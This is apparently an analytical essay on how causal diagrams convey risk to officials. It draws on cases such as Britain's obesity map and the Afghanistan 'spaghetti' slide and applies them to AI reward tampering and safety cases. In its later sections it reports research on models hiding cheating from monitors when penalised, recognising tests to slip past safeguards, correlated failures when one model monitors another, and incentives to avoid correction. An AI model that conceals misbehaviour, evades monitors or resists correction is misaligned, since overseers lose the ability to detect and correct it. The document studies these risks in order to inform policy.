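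The sketch is also much less complete than its structure might suggest. Some evidence boxes are blank, and others depend on future research. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. A simplified diagram with only the claims would hide these gaps. Readers of a pruned fault tree underestimated the causes they couldn't see, and officials might likewise give too little thought to missing evidence. Marking each claim "shown", "partly shown" or "not yet shown" would be a simple remedy, though it would need testing.

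The classroom experiments with argument diagrams are not much help here, because the students made their own diagrams instead of reading a safety case that someone else had drawn. A more useful trial would give some officials a CAE diagram and others an indented list like the one above, then ask both groups what would follow if, say, the continued training stopped working. The officials with the list could well do better, given how well tables did in the security experiments.

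### When the diagram claims more than the text

Even a reader who understands the notation can be misled if the words in the diagram differ from those in the document. Such a mismatch occurred in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that the top claim in the diagram was much broader than the claim in the text.

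| | Text of the paper | Top claim in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Often "severe harm via scheming" | Any "severe harm" |
| Certainty | "almost certainly incapable" | "could not" |
| System | Specific models, used inside the company | "AI model X in deployment Y" |

Someone who read only the diagram might think the claim also covered people misusing the model, which the paper did not set out to show. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader claim about harm intentionally, but an official with only the diagram could not tell that the text was more qualified.

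This problem is easier to fix than most problems with causal diagrams because readers don't have to learn anything. The top oval could say "Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company, is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming." This is longer than the original, but a busy reader is most likely to copy the top claim into a memo. Before such a diagram is published, a few people outside the field could look at it without the accompanying text and say which kinds of harm they think it rules out. If anyone mentioned misuse, the wording would still be too broad.

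## Causal diagrams in government documents outside AI

Participants in an experiment answer questions about a diagram without hearing others argue about it. Officials and politicians are more likely to see one in a report, a briefing or a news story, often alongside other people's opinions of it. Three well-known cases show what can happen in these settings: a British map of the causes of obesity, an American chart of the war in Afghanistan, and a chart of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health care law.

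The two American charts became known mainly for how confusing they looked. A diagram that helps officials in a meeting seldom makes the news, so famous cases can't show how often diagrams help or fail. These cases are more useful for showing how people use and misread diagrams.

### The obesity map

In 2007 Foresight, a British government programme that studies long-term problems, published a causal map of obesity with 108 variables and 304 arrows. Vandenbroeck, Goossens and Clemens explain in the project's technical report, *Tackling Obesities*, that the map was meant to help people understand the structure of the problem and to help policymakers devise and test responses.

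The three worked for a contractor that built the map over four workshops. Most attendees were experts from various disciplines, but some were policymakers or representatives of business and civil society. They began with a few feedback loops around "energy balance", the difference between the energy people take in and the energy they use, and then added other causes. In one loop of the finished map, people who get used to convenience food lose their cooking skills, which makes them want more of it.

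Solid arrows in the map mean that two things rise and fall together, and dashed arrows mean that one falls as the other rises. Alignment papers often use dashed arrows to show what a decision maker can see, so someone who has learned only one notation would misread the other.

The draft had 55 variables by the third workshop, where the organisers asked the experts what was missing and they suggested 42 more. There was also concern at the workshop that the map might become too complex to be useful for analysis and decisions. The final version had almost twice as many variables as that draft. Each addition may have been reasonable, but readers have to take in all of them at once.

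Vandenbroeck and colleagues advised readers of the obesity map to start with its parts, and supplied an atlas of 34 maps showing features such as the central loops and the clusters of related causes. But the main report, Foresight's *Tackling Obesities*, put the guide to interpreting the map in its fourth appendix, on page 151.

### What officials did with the map

*Tackling Obesities*, the Government Office for Science's review of the project's influence from 2008 to 2010, reports that the National Obesity Observatory, a public health body, used the map as a template for choosing topics and organising evidence. It also reports that Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, used the map to explain to visitors that many factors affect obesity and that the media have a "limited (though not insignificant)" effect. According to Foresight's own review of the first year, British research councils used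 parts of the map to plan their research. In these examples, the map served as an overview or a way to organise information, and nobody seems to have needed to follow a long chain of arrows.

Ofcom's use shows a risk that small diagrams don't have, because almost any single cause will look minor in a map with 108 variables. Ofcom may have been right about the media, but the number of other variables is not evidence for its view. Judging how much the media matters requires knowing how strong each link is, and when Vandenbroeck and colleagues asked experts to rate the links, they found that many areas lacked robust data. An AI company could similarly use a huge map of AI risk to make its own training methods look like a small part of the problem.

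The lack of data also made the map less useful for testing policies. The project collected 56 ideas for reducing obesity, chose 17 for closer study and marked most of them on the map. This showed which causes each idea would affect, but not which idea would work best. In the experiments on everyday choices, a simplified version of the same map didn't help people choose either, unless the researchers cut it down further or highlighted the relevant part.

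In January 2008 the government published an obesity strategy with £372 million of funding over three years. The strategy drew heavily on Foresight's work, but it is impossible to say how much the map contributed. Obesity was already a government priority, and ministers could have acted on the project's projections without ever looking at the map. Foresight projected that if trends continued, 60% of men and half of women would be obese by 2050, at a cost of about £50 billion a year.

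In *Dusting off Foresight's obesity report* (2017), Susan Jebb, a scientific adviser to Foresight's obesity project, credits its map with creating a more balanced understanding of how individuals and their surroundings contribute to obesity. But she writes that people sometimes derided the map's complexity, and that the project's most tangible effect was perhaps its economic model, which health agencies continued to use.

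The ratings that the Government Office for Science collected are less informative. On average, 22 respondents gave the project's report 8.4 out of 10 for usefulness in their work. The questionnaire went to people and organisations with some involvement in the project, and the contributors included Jebb. Officials who had glanced at the map and given up probably did not receive it. The question also covered the whole report, so a high score could reflect the projections or the scientific reviews rather than the map.

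### Did the map change policy?

The map's main lesson was that obesity has many causes outside individuals' control. *Tackling Obesities*, a commentary by Savona, Rutter and Cummins ten years later, describes the project as highly influential in research but says that policy still suffered from "lifestyle drift", in which governments kept returning to measures aimed at changing individual behaviour and made little progress on the price and marketing of unhealthy food. Rutter had worked at the National Obesity Observatory, so this criticism doesn't come from people who disliked the project.

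Theis and White (2021), in *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?*, examined 689 policies in 14 government strategies published between 1992 and 2020. Most of the policies relied on people to change their own behaviour. Eight of the strategies, containing 291 of the policies, came out after the map. Over the whole period, the share of people with obesity did not fall. Theis and White suggest that governments learned little from earlier failures and repeatedly proposed similar or identical policies, often without saying how they would carry them out.

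The record shows that officials can praise a diagram, cite it and fund a strategy based on it without acting on its main lesson. They may have understood the lesson perfectly well but found it politically harder to restrict food companies than to print leaflets. This doesn't prove that the map failed, because we can't know what policy England would have adopted without it. That policy might have relied on individuals even more. Jebb notes that obesity rose more slowly than the project had projected, but adds that it would be foolish to give the report the credit.

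Finegood, Merth and Rutter (2010) tried to make the map easier to use. They report a worry that its complexity would lead people to "despair and retreat from the problem". They reduced it to eight boxes, one for the central loops and seven for the clusters around them. The thickness of each arrow showed how many of the original links it replaced. The thickest stood for 22 links from food production to food consumption, while no links ran directly the other way.

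Thicker lines represent more links, which a reader could easily mistake for stronger effects. The border around physiology, for example, is thick because the original map has 33 links among its physiological variables, compared with eight among those for the physical activity environment. Finegood and colleagues weren't sure whether such patterns reflected reality or only the perceptions of the people who made the map. The technical report gives some reason to suspect the second, since it says that the number of variables in each area partly reflects how much evidence was available. Physiology also had its own workshop because that part of the draft had seemed underdeveloped, and this may have made its border thicker.

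### The Afghanistan slide

In the summer of 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who led American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, saw a slide in Kabul so tangled that people compared it to spaghetti. "When we understand that slide, we'll have won the war," he said, and the room laughed. The Star-Bulletin's *We have met the enemy and he is PowerPoint* (2010) reported the story the following April, after the slide had spread online.

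Press accounts disagreed about where the chart came from. The magazine GOOD credited the Office of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officers. NBR's *US army creates world's worst PowerPoint slide* (2010) credited the British firm PA Consulting, but wrote that McChrystal had shown the chart to others. The best evidence is Moynihan's letter to *The Times*, *Afghan spaghetti* (2010), which confirms that PA produced it. The letter is credible on this point because the firm had little to gain from claiming a widely mocked chart. The Joint Chiefs' office may have been the client or the audience.

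The accounts also differ on what the chart was for. Jon Moynihan describes it as a picture of "the current Afghan environment", made with system dynamics, a method for modelling how quantities build up and affect one another. GOOD presented it as an outline of the entire American strategy. The difference matters because complexity may be accurate in a picture of a war, but in a plan it suggests that nobody knows what to do. Someone who saw only the slide could easily mistake its arrows for actions the army intended to take.

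The original presentation, *Dynamic Planning for COIN in Afghanistan* (COIN is short for counterinsurgency), introduces the subject more gently. It first divides the population into supporters of the government, supporters of the insurgency and neutral people. The army has to persuade insurgents to become neutral, bring neutral people over to the government's side, and keep existing supporters. The presenter's notes describe each group as a "reservoir", so the audience can imagine people flowing from one to another. Later slides add more factors until the diagram reaches its full complexity.

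Anyone who saw the chart only as a single picture missed that order, the notes and probably the central idea of moving people between three groups. They had to find their own starting point among the arrows. Readers could have similar trouble with a full diagram of reward tampering if somebody copied it out of a briefing that had introduced one route at a time.

But introducing the diagram one piece at a time did not win over everyone who saw it. A writer at the website VizWorld read the presentation with its notes and thought many of its ideas were good but terribly presented. A commenter there mocked the "increasing level of spaghetti-ness" up to about the twentieth slide. Both were reading a file without a speaker to guide them, so their reactions are not a fair test of the live briefing.

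Moynihan responded to the ridicule by criticising oversimplification. He agreed that people overuse PowerPoint, but argued that the chart's method suited a highly complex situation. This is a reasonable defence of the model but a weaker one of the slide, because planners can use a detailed model without showing all of it to a general. McChrystal's joke doesn't establish whether the chart aided understanding, and the chart may have helped the people who built it or planned with it.

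### A chart of the Affordable Care Act

The third chart was designed to look complicated. In July 2010 Republicans on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, then in the minority, released a chart of the new health care law. Their press release, *America's New Health Care System Revealed* (2010), advertised the law's "bewildering complexity". The chart is an organisation chart, so its lines don't represent cause and effect, but it shows how politicians can use the look of boxes and lines as an argument.

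In the Joint Economic Committee's *Your New Health Care System*, the chart uses coloured shapes for what was new and cream shapes for what already existed, according to its key. The one exception is the health secretary, whose post already existed but who appears in colour as "essentially the new health czar". This makes the law look a little more novel than it would have if the chart had followed its key.

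The committee's staff also combined 22 smaller bodies, 26 pilot programmes and 59 grant programmes into three boxes. Drawing these separately would have added more than 100 shapes. Kevin Brady, one of the Republicans behind the chart, used this simplification as a further argument. According to National Review, he said that the chart showed only about a third of the law's complexity and that "It's actually worse than this."

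The number of boxes in the chart doesn't show whether the law made health care harder to use, though Brady may have been right that the law was complicated. A new website for comparing insurance plans, for example, adds a box but may save each person several phone calls. One of the committee's members nevertheless treated the chart as a preview of what patients would face, writing in Townhall's *It's Not Pretty* that a "monstrosity of bureaucracy" would soon stand between families and timely care.

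A fair test of the argument would need a rival chart. A supporter could have drawn the law as one person who loses a job and needs insurance would see it, using perhaps five boxes. Both charts could be accurate, and each would make the law look the way its maker wanted. A third chart could have shown the system before the law at the same level of detail. The Washington Times (2010) printed the critics' chart alongside the one Republicans had used against the plan before it passed. Readers could see how the critics' picture had changed, but they had no other view of the law to compare it with.

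Vandenbroeck and colleagues also drew a conclusion from the look of their obesity map, writing that its large number of variables and links was "a clear confirmation" that obesity is a complex problem, which calls for a broad, long-term policy. The Republicans used a crowded chart to argue that government was doing too much. In both cases, the group making the argument had decided how many boxes to draw. Obesity surely does have many causes, but the evidence for that is in the research behind the arrows. A crowded diagram of AI risk could support a call for broad regulation or help opponents make that regulation look absurd, and an official shouldn't accept either argument just because the diagram is crowded.

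### Who gains from a system map

The obesity map drew on several policymakers and many experts, but most officials who saw it had no part in making it. In participatory system mapping, people who work on a problem build the map together. CECAN, a research centre that develops evaluation methods, wrote official British guidance on complex policies to accompany the Treasury's evaluation handbook. CECAN's *Handling Complexity in Policy Evaluation* (2020) introduces this guidance, which the government updated in 2025 as Bicket, Christie and colleagues' *Handling complexity in policy evaluation*. The guidance is for evaluators, who have time to study a policy in detail and so have different needs from a minister with ten minutes.

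CECAN has tried mapping with several government bodies. *Participatory Systems Mapping in action* (Barbrook-Johnson, 2020) describes one case, in which mapping helped evaluate the Renewable Heat Incentive, a scheme that paid people to produce heat from renewable sources. The mapping was meant to bring together an unusual mix of people, including officials from two departments, farmers' representatives, developers and the National Grid (CECAN slides, 2018). The evaluators could then use the map to decide what data to collect, so the exercise could have been worthwhile even if few others ever looked at the map.

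Research on a closely related method has had similar results. *Group model building* (2014) reviews this research and reports generally positive results. The method seemed to improve people's understanding of a problem, make them more confident in thinking about systems and help them agree on what to do. These benefits are for the people who build a model, and they don't show that someone who receives the finished diagram will gain anything. This fits the classroom experiments, in which students who drew their own diagrams did best once the diagrams were no longer available. But people who agree to spend a day mapping may already be interested, and a good discussion without a map might also have helped them agree.

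The obesity map also mostly fits this pattern. The National Obesity Observatory, which made some of the fullest use of it, told reviewers that it "grew out of involvement with the Foresight project". Vandenbroeck and colleagues had expected such a model to be appreciated by those "deeply involved in the construction or study" of it. However, a Canadian academic built a university course around the map, so readers can benefit from a map they didn't make if they have a teacher and enough time.

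Maps can still be useful to people higher up, but perhaps only for a simple message. In another CECAN project, on managing the sea off North Devon and Suffolk, one purpose of the map was to communicate "up" how complex things were on the ground. A senior official can see that complexity at a glance, but would need the details to choose between two fishing rules.

Who takes part also affects what the map contains. Guidance for civil servants by the Government Office for Science (2022) calls the decision to include or exclude parts of a system a "pragmatic judgement call" and advises people to be open about it. A later European project on obesity, described in the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Foresight obesity map*, worked with young people in six countries to map the obstacles they face. They may well name obstacles that physiologists would miss. A map of reward tampering drawn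 only by engineers from AI companies would probably show the reward function in great detail and all regulators as a single box.

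## Diagrams in AI policy reports, briefings and courses

Officials are more likely to learn about AI risk from a government-backed report or a meeting than from a research paper containing a CID. Reports for policymakers contain many figures, but few of the figures examined here show causes. Advocates and teachers have made causal diagrams of AI risk and related dangers, but they have published only opinions about these diagrams, not tests of them.

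### How international reports explain reward hacking

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on advanced AI for policymakers, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The section has no causal diagram. Its two figures are an excerpt from OpenAI o3's reasoning about whether it is taking a test and a chart of how well two models did on tasks that would help a system copy itself.

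The section explains reward hacking in a sentence, as finding "unintended shortcuts that score well" without fulfilling the intended goal. It doesn't treat reward tampering separately. A separate box describes two experiments that show how a model's goals can go wrong, and an official could retell either one without learning any notation. In one, people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing those people that the systems' answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In the other, an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place kept going there after researchers moved the coin.

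*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international statement, describes reward hacking as AI systems finding loopholes in evaluations and calls it a leading concern among evaluation developers. Bengio and colleagues also worry about evaluations, because a model that cheats on a test could hide a dangerous ability until people are already using the model.

The diamond in a causal influence diagram (CID) usually represents the training score, but regulators are more likely to see the results of safety tests. A CID shown to officials in which tampering affects only the training score would leave out the effect that concerns them most, which is the effect on those test results.

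The table lists some of the figures in the safety report and one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (OECD, 2024) clarifies what the organisation's AI principles cover. The OECD's online explanation of the definition includes a simplified overview of an AI system.

| Source | Subject | Kind of figure | What it shows |
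|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Neural networks | Nodes and connections | How artificial neurons connect |
| | Building an AI system | Stages | The usual order of the work |
| | Loss of control | Extracts and a chart | What models wrote and how they scored |
| | Human autonomy | Concept diagram | How autonomy relates to three other ideas |
| | Managing risk | Cycle | Activities that organisations repeat |
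| | Layers of safeguards | "Swiss cheese" diagram | How one defence can make up for flaws in another |
| OECD | What an AI system is | Simplified overview | One way that development can relate to use |

The sample is small and hand-picked, and it doesn't include every figure in the safety report. It also leaves out NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the European Commission's material on the AI Act, which many officials may use more often. The table therefore can't show how common causal diagrams are in AI policy.

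### Where a diagram might help, and where words do better

According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems could escape control only if they had sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity. Relevant features of the environment include how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do.

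Someone might draw this as three arrows into a node for loss of control, but the arrows wouldn't show that all three conditions are necessary. An official who thought any one of them was enough would see little point in limiting a system's permissions, since two other causes would remain. If all three are necessary, removing the opportunity could by itself prevent loss of control. A fault tree or the phrase "all three" can show this difference.

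A causal diagram might be more useful for another of the report's findings. Bengio and colleagues write that penalising models for evading oversight can lead them to produce outputs that escape monitoring instead of doing what developers intended. Suppose a company starts penalising cheating and then detects less of it. There are at least two possible explanations:

- penalty → less cheating → fewer cases detected
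- penalty → better concealment → fewer cases detected

The company's figures would look the same in either case, but only the first would be good news. An official who saw the two lines together might ask how the company knows which one applies. But a sentence or two of prose can make the same point, and the routes are about as short as the ones where Corter and colleagues found that diagrams gave little advantage over text.

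### What readers could infer from the Swiss cheese diagram

The safety report's "Swiss cheese" diagram is about whether safeguards will work. In the usual form of this diagram, each slice of cheese is a defence and the holes are its flaws. A hazard causes harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. An arrow through the slices shows the hazard's path. In a causal diagram, an arrow from one defence to the next would instead mean that the first affects the second.

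According to the report's caption, several layers can compensate for flaws in individual layers and "offer much stronger protection against risks". The nearby text adds that the safeguards should be independent. It compares them with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is completely effective alone. Those measures fail for largely different reasons, so using all three helps a great deal.

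A reader who sees only the slices could assume that AI safeguards are just as independent. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same action once in a thousand times:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If a shared weakness defeats all three safeguards at once in 5% of cases, while each still misses one action in ten overall, all three fail together about once in 20 times. That is about 50 times as often as if their failures were independent. The drawing could have the same number of slices in both cases, with the same number of holes in each slice.

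This kind of weakness is plausible for AI. Elsewhere in the report, Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same underlying model may fail in related ways. A company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another could have this problem. A model that recognises when it is being tested might also use that ability to get past several kinds of test. The Browns Ferry fire, which disabled five cooling systems at once, is an engineering example of the same problem. An official looking at a Swiss cheese diagram should therefore ask what could defeat two slices at once.

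The OECD's figure shows development and deployment as phases of an AI system's life. The OECD says in a note that this is only one possible relationship, and that organisations using a system may continue to train it, which can significantly change its behaviour. Without the note, a reader might make a different mistake and conclude that training ends before anyone uses the system, and that a reward function can do no harm after that. But a system that is still learning from scores could have a reason to influence them.

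This note is good because it names something specific that the figure omits and gives an example. But it only helps people who read it, and anyone who copies the figure into a slide could easily leave out the note.

The caption for the diagram of human autonomy is less helpful. It says that the figure represents "the relationship between autonomy, authenticity, agency, and competence", but not what kind of relationship. According to the text, autonomy involves authenticity (having values that are one's own) and agency (being able to act on one's choices), and competence supports both. So authenticity is part of autonomy, while competence helps to produce it. A reader who took every link as cause and effect would misunderstand the link between authenticity and autonomy.

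### Causal diagrams for risk managers

The safety report does mention causal diagrams, but as tools for people who manage risks. Bengio and colleagues list the fishbone diagram, in which possible causes branch off a central line leading to a problem, and note that researchers have proposed using it to analyse AI incidents. They also list the bowtie method, which shows where an organisation could add controls before and after a harmful event.

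A bowtie puts the event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For reward tampering, it might contain these paths:

- the system's access to its scoring rule → tampering
- tampering → misleading test results → release of an unsafe system

Isolating the rule would act on the first path, before tampering happens, and outside audits could act on the second. This layout would suit an official choosing between preventing tampering and limiting the damage. It would also leave room to show monitoring and the decision to release a system.

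The safety report lists these methods without comparing how well people understand them. It also says there is limited evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world. Its mention of the bowtie is therefore a reason to try one in a briefing, but not evidence that it would help.

### What ControlAI learned from briefing lawmakers

The most detailed account of such briefings comes from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of advanced AI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI also held eight meetings with staff alone.

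About 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their offices were small, and hardly any had someone with time to research the subject. A typical briefing lasted 45 minutes, so explaining notation would have left considerably less time for everything else.

García Martínez found it effective to begin by citing authorities. The briefers showed parliamentarians the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with a list of the scientists and company leaders who had signed it, before explaining the reasons for the concern. They also used opinion polls, comparisons with bridges, medicines and aircraft, and an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers. Parliamentarians often asked to keep the recent press articles that García Martínez showed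 them.

The article recommends plain explanations and memorable phrases such as "AI is grown, not built". Parliamentarians have to explain their position to constituents and colleagues, and García Martínez thinks they will be reluctant to speak about an argument they can't repeat. Someone who can explain an argument in their own words has probably understood it.

The article doesn't mention using a diagram. One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met publicly backed its campaign, although people had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. An organisation can therefore win support from lawmakers with methods that don't seem to depend on diagrams. This isn't evidence that diagrams fail, since the briefers may never have tried one.

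Support is a poor measure of understanding, however. A lawmaker could sign because Nobel laureates had signed, without being able to explain how people might lose control of an AI system. Lawmakers who agreed to a meeting may also have been more sympathetic than those who didn't. And every meeting combined several kinds of persuasion, with no comparison group, so nobody can tell which kinds worked.

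García Martínez also posted the article on the discussion site LessWrong, as leticiagarcia (2025). One commenter there concluded from the results that if a campaign could move officials to act by raising fears, lobbyists with something more attractive to offer should be able to move even more of them. Another commenter thought this was too cynical. The first commenter's point applies equally to small diagrams that steer people's choices.

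### Misconceptions in the meetings

The briefings also provide some evidence about what officials believe before anyone explains the risk. García Martínez encountered versions of two beliefs from the earlier sketch of interviews about reward tampering, and a third belief about company boards. The last column of the table is a judgement about the four-box diagram, not a test result.

| Belief | García Martínez's reply | Would the four-box diagram correct it? |
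|---|---|---|
| A system must be conscious or evil to scheme | It may only have worked out that another strategy serves its goals better | Partly, because it shows a route to a higher score that needs no malice |
| An engineer must have programmed the behaviour | Developers don't write an AI system's abilities line by line | No, because it doesn't show how training works |
| The company's board would stop a dangerous project | Boards don't always prevent harm | No, because it has no box for the company |

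These are one advocate's recollections, and García Martínez doesn't report how many people held each belief. But they suggest that a briefing should address the second belief, that engineers write all of a system's behaviour, before showing the diagram. Otherwise, someone who holds that belief could look at the arrow from the system to the scoring rule and conclude that an engineer put it there on purpose.

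Another commenter on LessWrong passed on advice from civil servants to explain things to politicians as if to a 12-year-old, and to make one key point, or two at most. The four-box diagram fits that limit, with one point for each of its two routes. A briefer could leave false data, monitoring and commercial pressure for questions, but the official may then learn about only the two routes.

García Martínez's advice on feedback could help anyone testing a diagram. Parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time, so their praise is weak evidence. Staff ask more questions and are more open about what they don't understand, so their meetings are a good place to test new material. García Martínez suggests keeping about 80% of a briefing the same and experimenting with the rest. A briefer could use part of the remaining 20% to show staff the four boxes, ask them to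 explain the risk back, and note which route they forget.

### Convergence Analysis's paths to catastrophe

Some advocates have drawn causal diagrams for a wider audience than alignment researchers. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis presents a series of them about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The diagrams cover dangerous technology in general, with AI as one case among several. The post builds them up gradually from an example about bioengineering, and the main chain has six steps:

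developing dangerous information → spreading it → using it → a harmful event → the collapse of civilisation → existential catastrophe

The post then adds three shortcuts. The scientists who develop a pathogen might release it themselves, so nobody has to spread the information. The pathogen might escape from a laboratory by accident, so nobody has to use it deliberately. A harmful event might end humanity without a period of collapse first.

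There are now three ways to reach the harmful event and two ways to get from there to catastrophe, which makes six routes. Only two involve spreading the information, so secrecy would leave four open, though it could still remove most of the danger if the two routes it blocks were by far the most probable. The routes are fairly easy to see in the diagram, but a reader working from separate sentences would have much more to keep track of, because the longest route has five arrows.

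Most of the arrows show that one step could lead to another, but green arrows run from an intervention to the step it targets and mean that the intervention should make that step less likely or change how it happens. Someone who read a green arrow like the others might think that better laboratory safety leads to research accidents. The colour prevents this mistake only if the reader knows what green means and has a colour copy.

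The post acknowledges that the diagrams don't try to capture feedback loops, interactions between risks, numerical estimates, or slow catastrophes such as global warming. The diagrams also don't show what an AI system is trying to achieve. An official could use them to see where a safeguard might act, but not to understand why a system would tamper with its reward.

The author expects the diagrams to help people analyse and communicate about risks, and find and compare interventions. The post's evidence is a set of worked examples, which show that the diagrams can represent risks and interventions. The post doesn't report any test of what people learned from using a diagram.

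Readers' comments are the closest thing to feedback on the diagrams. Several commenters called them useful. One had drawn a causal map of all global risks, found that its many tangled elements made it hard to read, and thought that maps with fewer than ten elements suited people better. That is a sensible rule of thumb, although Korshakova and colleagues found no sharp limit.

Another reader asked how to compare two researchers' diagrams of the same risk. The author replied that the diagrams could reveal a path that one researcher had overlooked. But if the researchers agreed about the paths and disagreed about the probabilities, the diagrams alone wouldn't show why their views differed. The author suggested writing a probability on each path or step and discussing the differences.

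This could help a committee that hears from conflicting experts by showing which step they disagree about. It would also give the committee numbers that might look more reliable than they are. The people who commented had chosen to read a long post about existential risk, so their approval is weak evidence of how a committee would react.

### CIDs in tutorials and courses

CIDs reach newcomers mainly through material that alignment researchers have written for one another or for students. Hammond and colleagues promise a "succinct but accessible" explanation in their lawn tutorial, the second post in a series on the causal foundations of safe AGI. The tutorial starts with a single arrow from a sprinkler to some grass and goes on to introduce nine kinds of model, covering three kinds of question in situations with no agent, one agent or several.

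One step in the middle shows how quickly the difficulty rises. The sprinkler is on, the grass is green, and the tutorial asks whether the grass would have been green if the sprinkler had been off. To answer, it draws a "twin graph" with two copies of the sprinkler and the grass, one for the real world and one for the imagined world, and a rain node that both worlds share. It then works through three steps:

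1. The sprinkler runs only when it isn't raining, so it can't be raining.
2. In the imagined world, someone turns the sprinkler off.
3. The grass then has neither rain nor the sprinkler, so it isn't green.

A student who will go on to more complicated cases needs the twin graph, because the formal definition of an instrumental control incentive relies on the same kind of comparison. An official could follow the three sentences without the graph. Material that suits the student may therefore be a poor model for a briefing, even when it uses an everyday example.

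The five comments under the tutorial debate whether two observers would divide the world into the same variables, so they don't show whether the tutorial worked for beginners. One reply, apparently from a co-author, describes causality as mostly "a descriptive language to talk clearly and precisely" about AI systems. That is a reasonable aim, though more modest than teaching the public.

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, including a popular introductory one, released a 23-minute narration of *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2025) on its AI Safety Fundamentals podcast in January 2025. The article summarises research on how training gives AI systems incentives, for example to avoid correction or manipulate users. The narration shows that BlueDot thought the subject suitable for its listeners, but not that its current syllabus includes CIDs.

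People who only listen to the audio narration learn about the diagrams without seeing them. A course could test whether seeing the diagrams helps by randomly assigning students to the recording or the illustrated article, then asking both groups which changes to a system would remove its incentive to tamper. If the listeners did just as well, the diagrams would have added little for those students.
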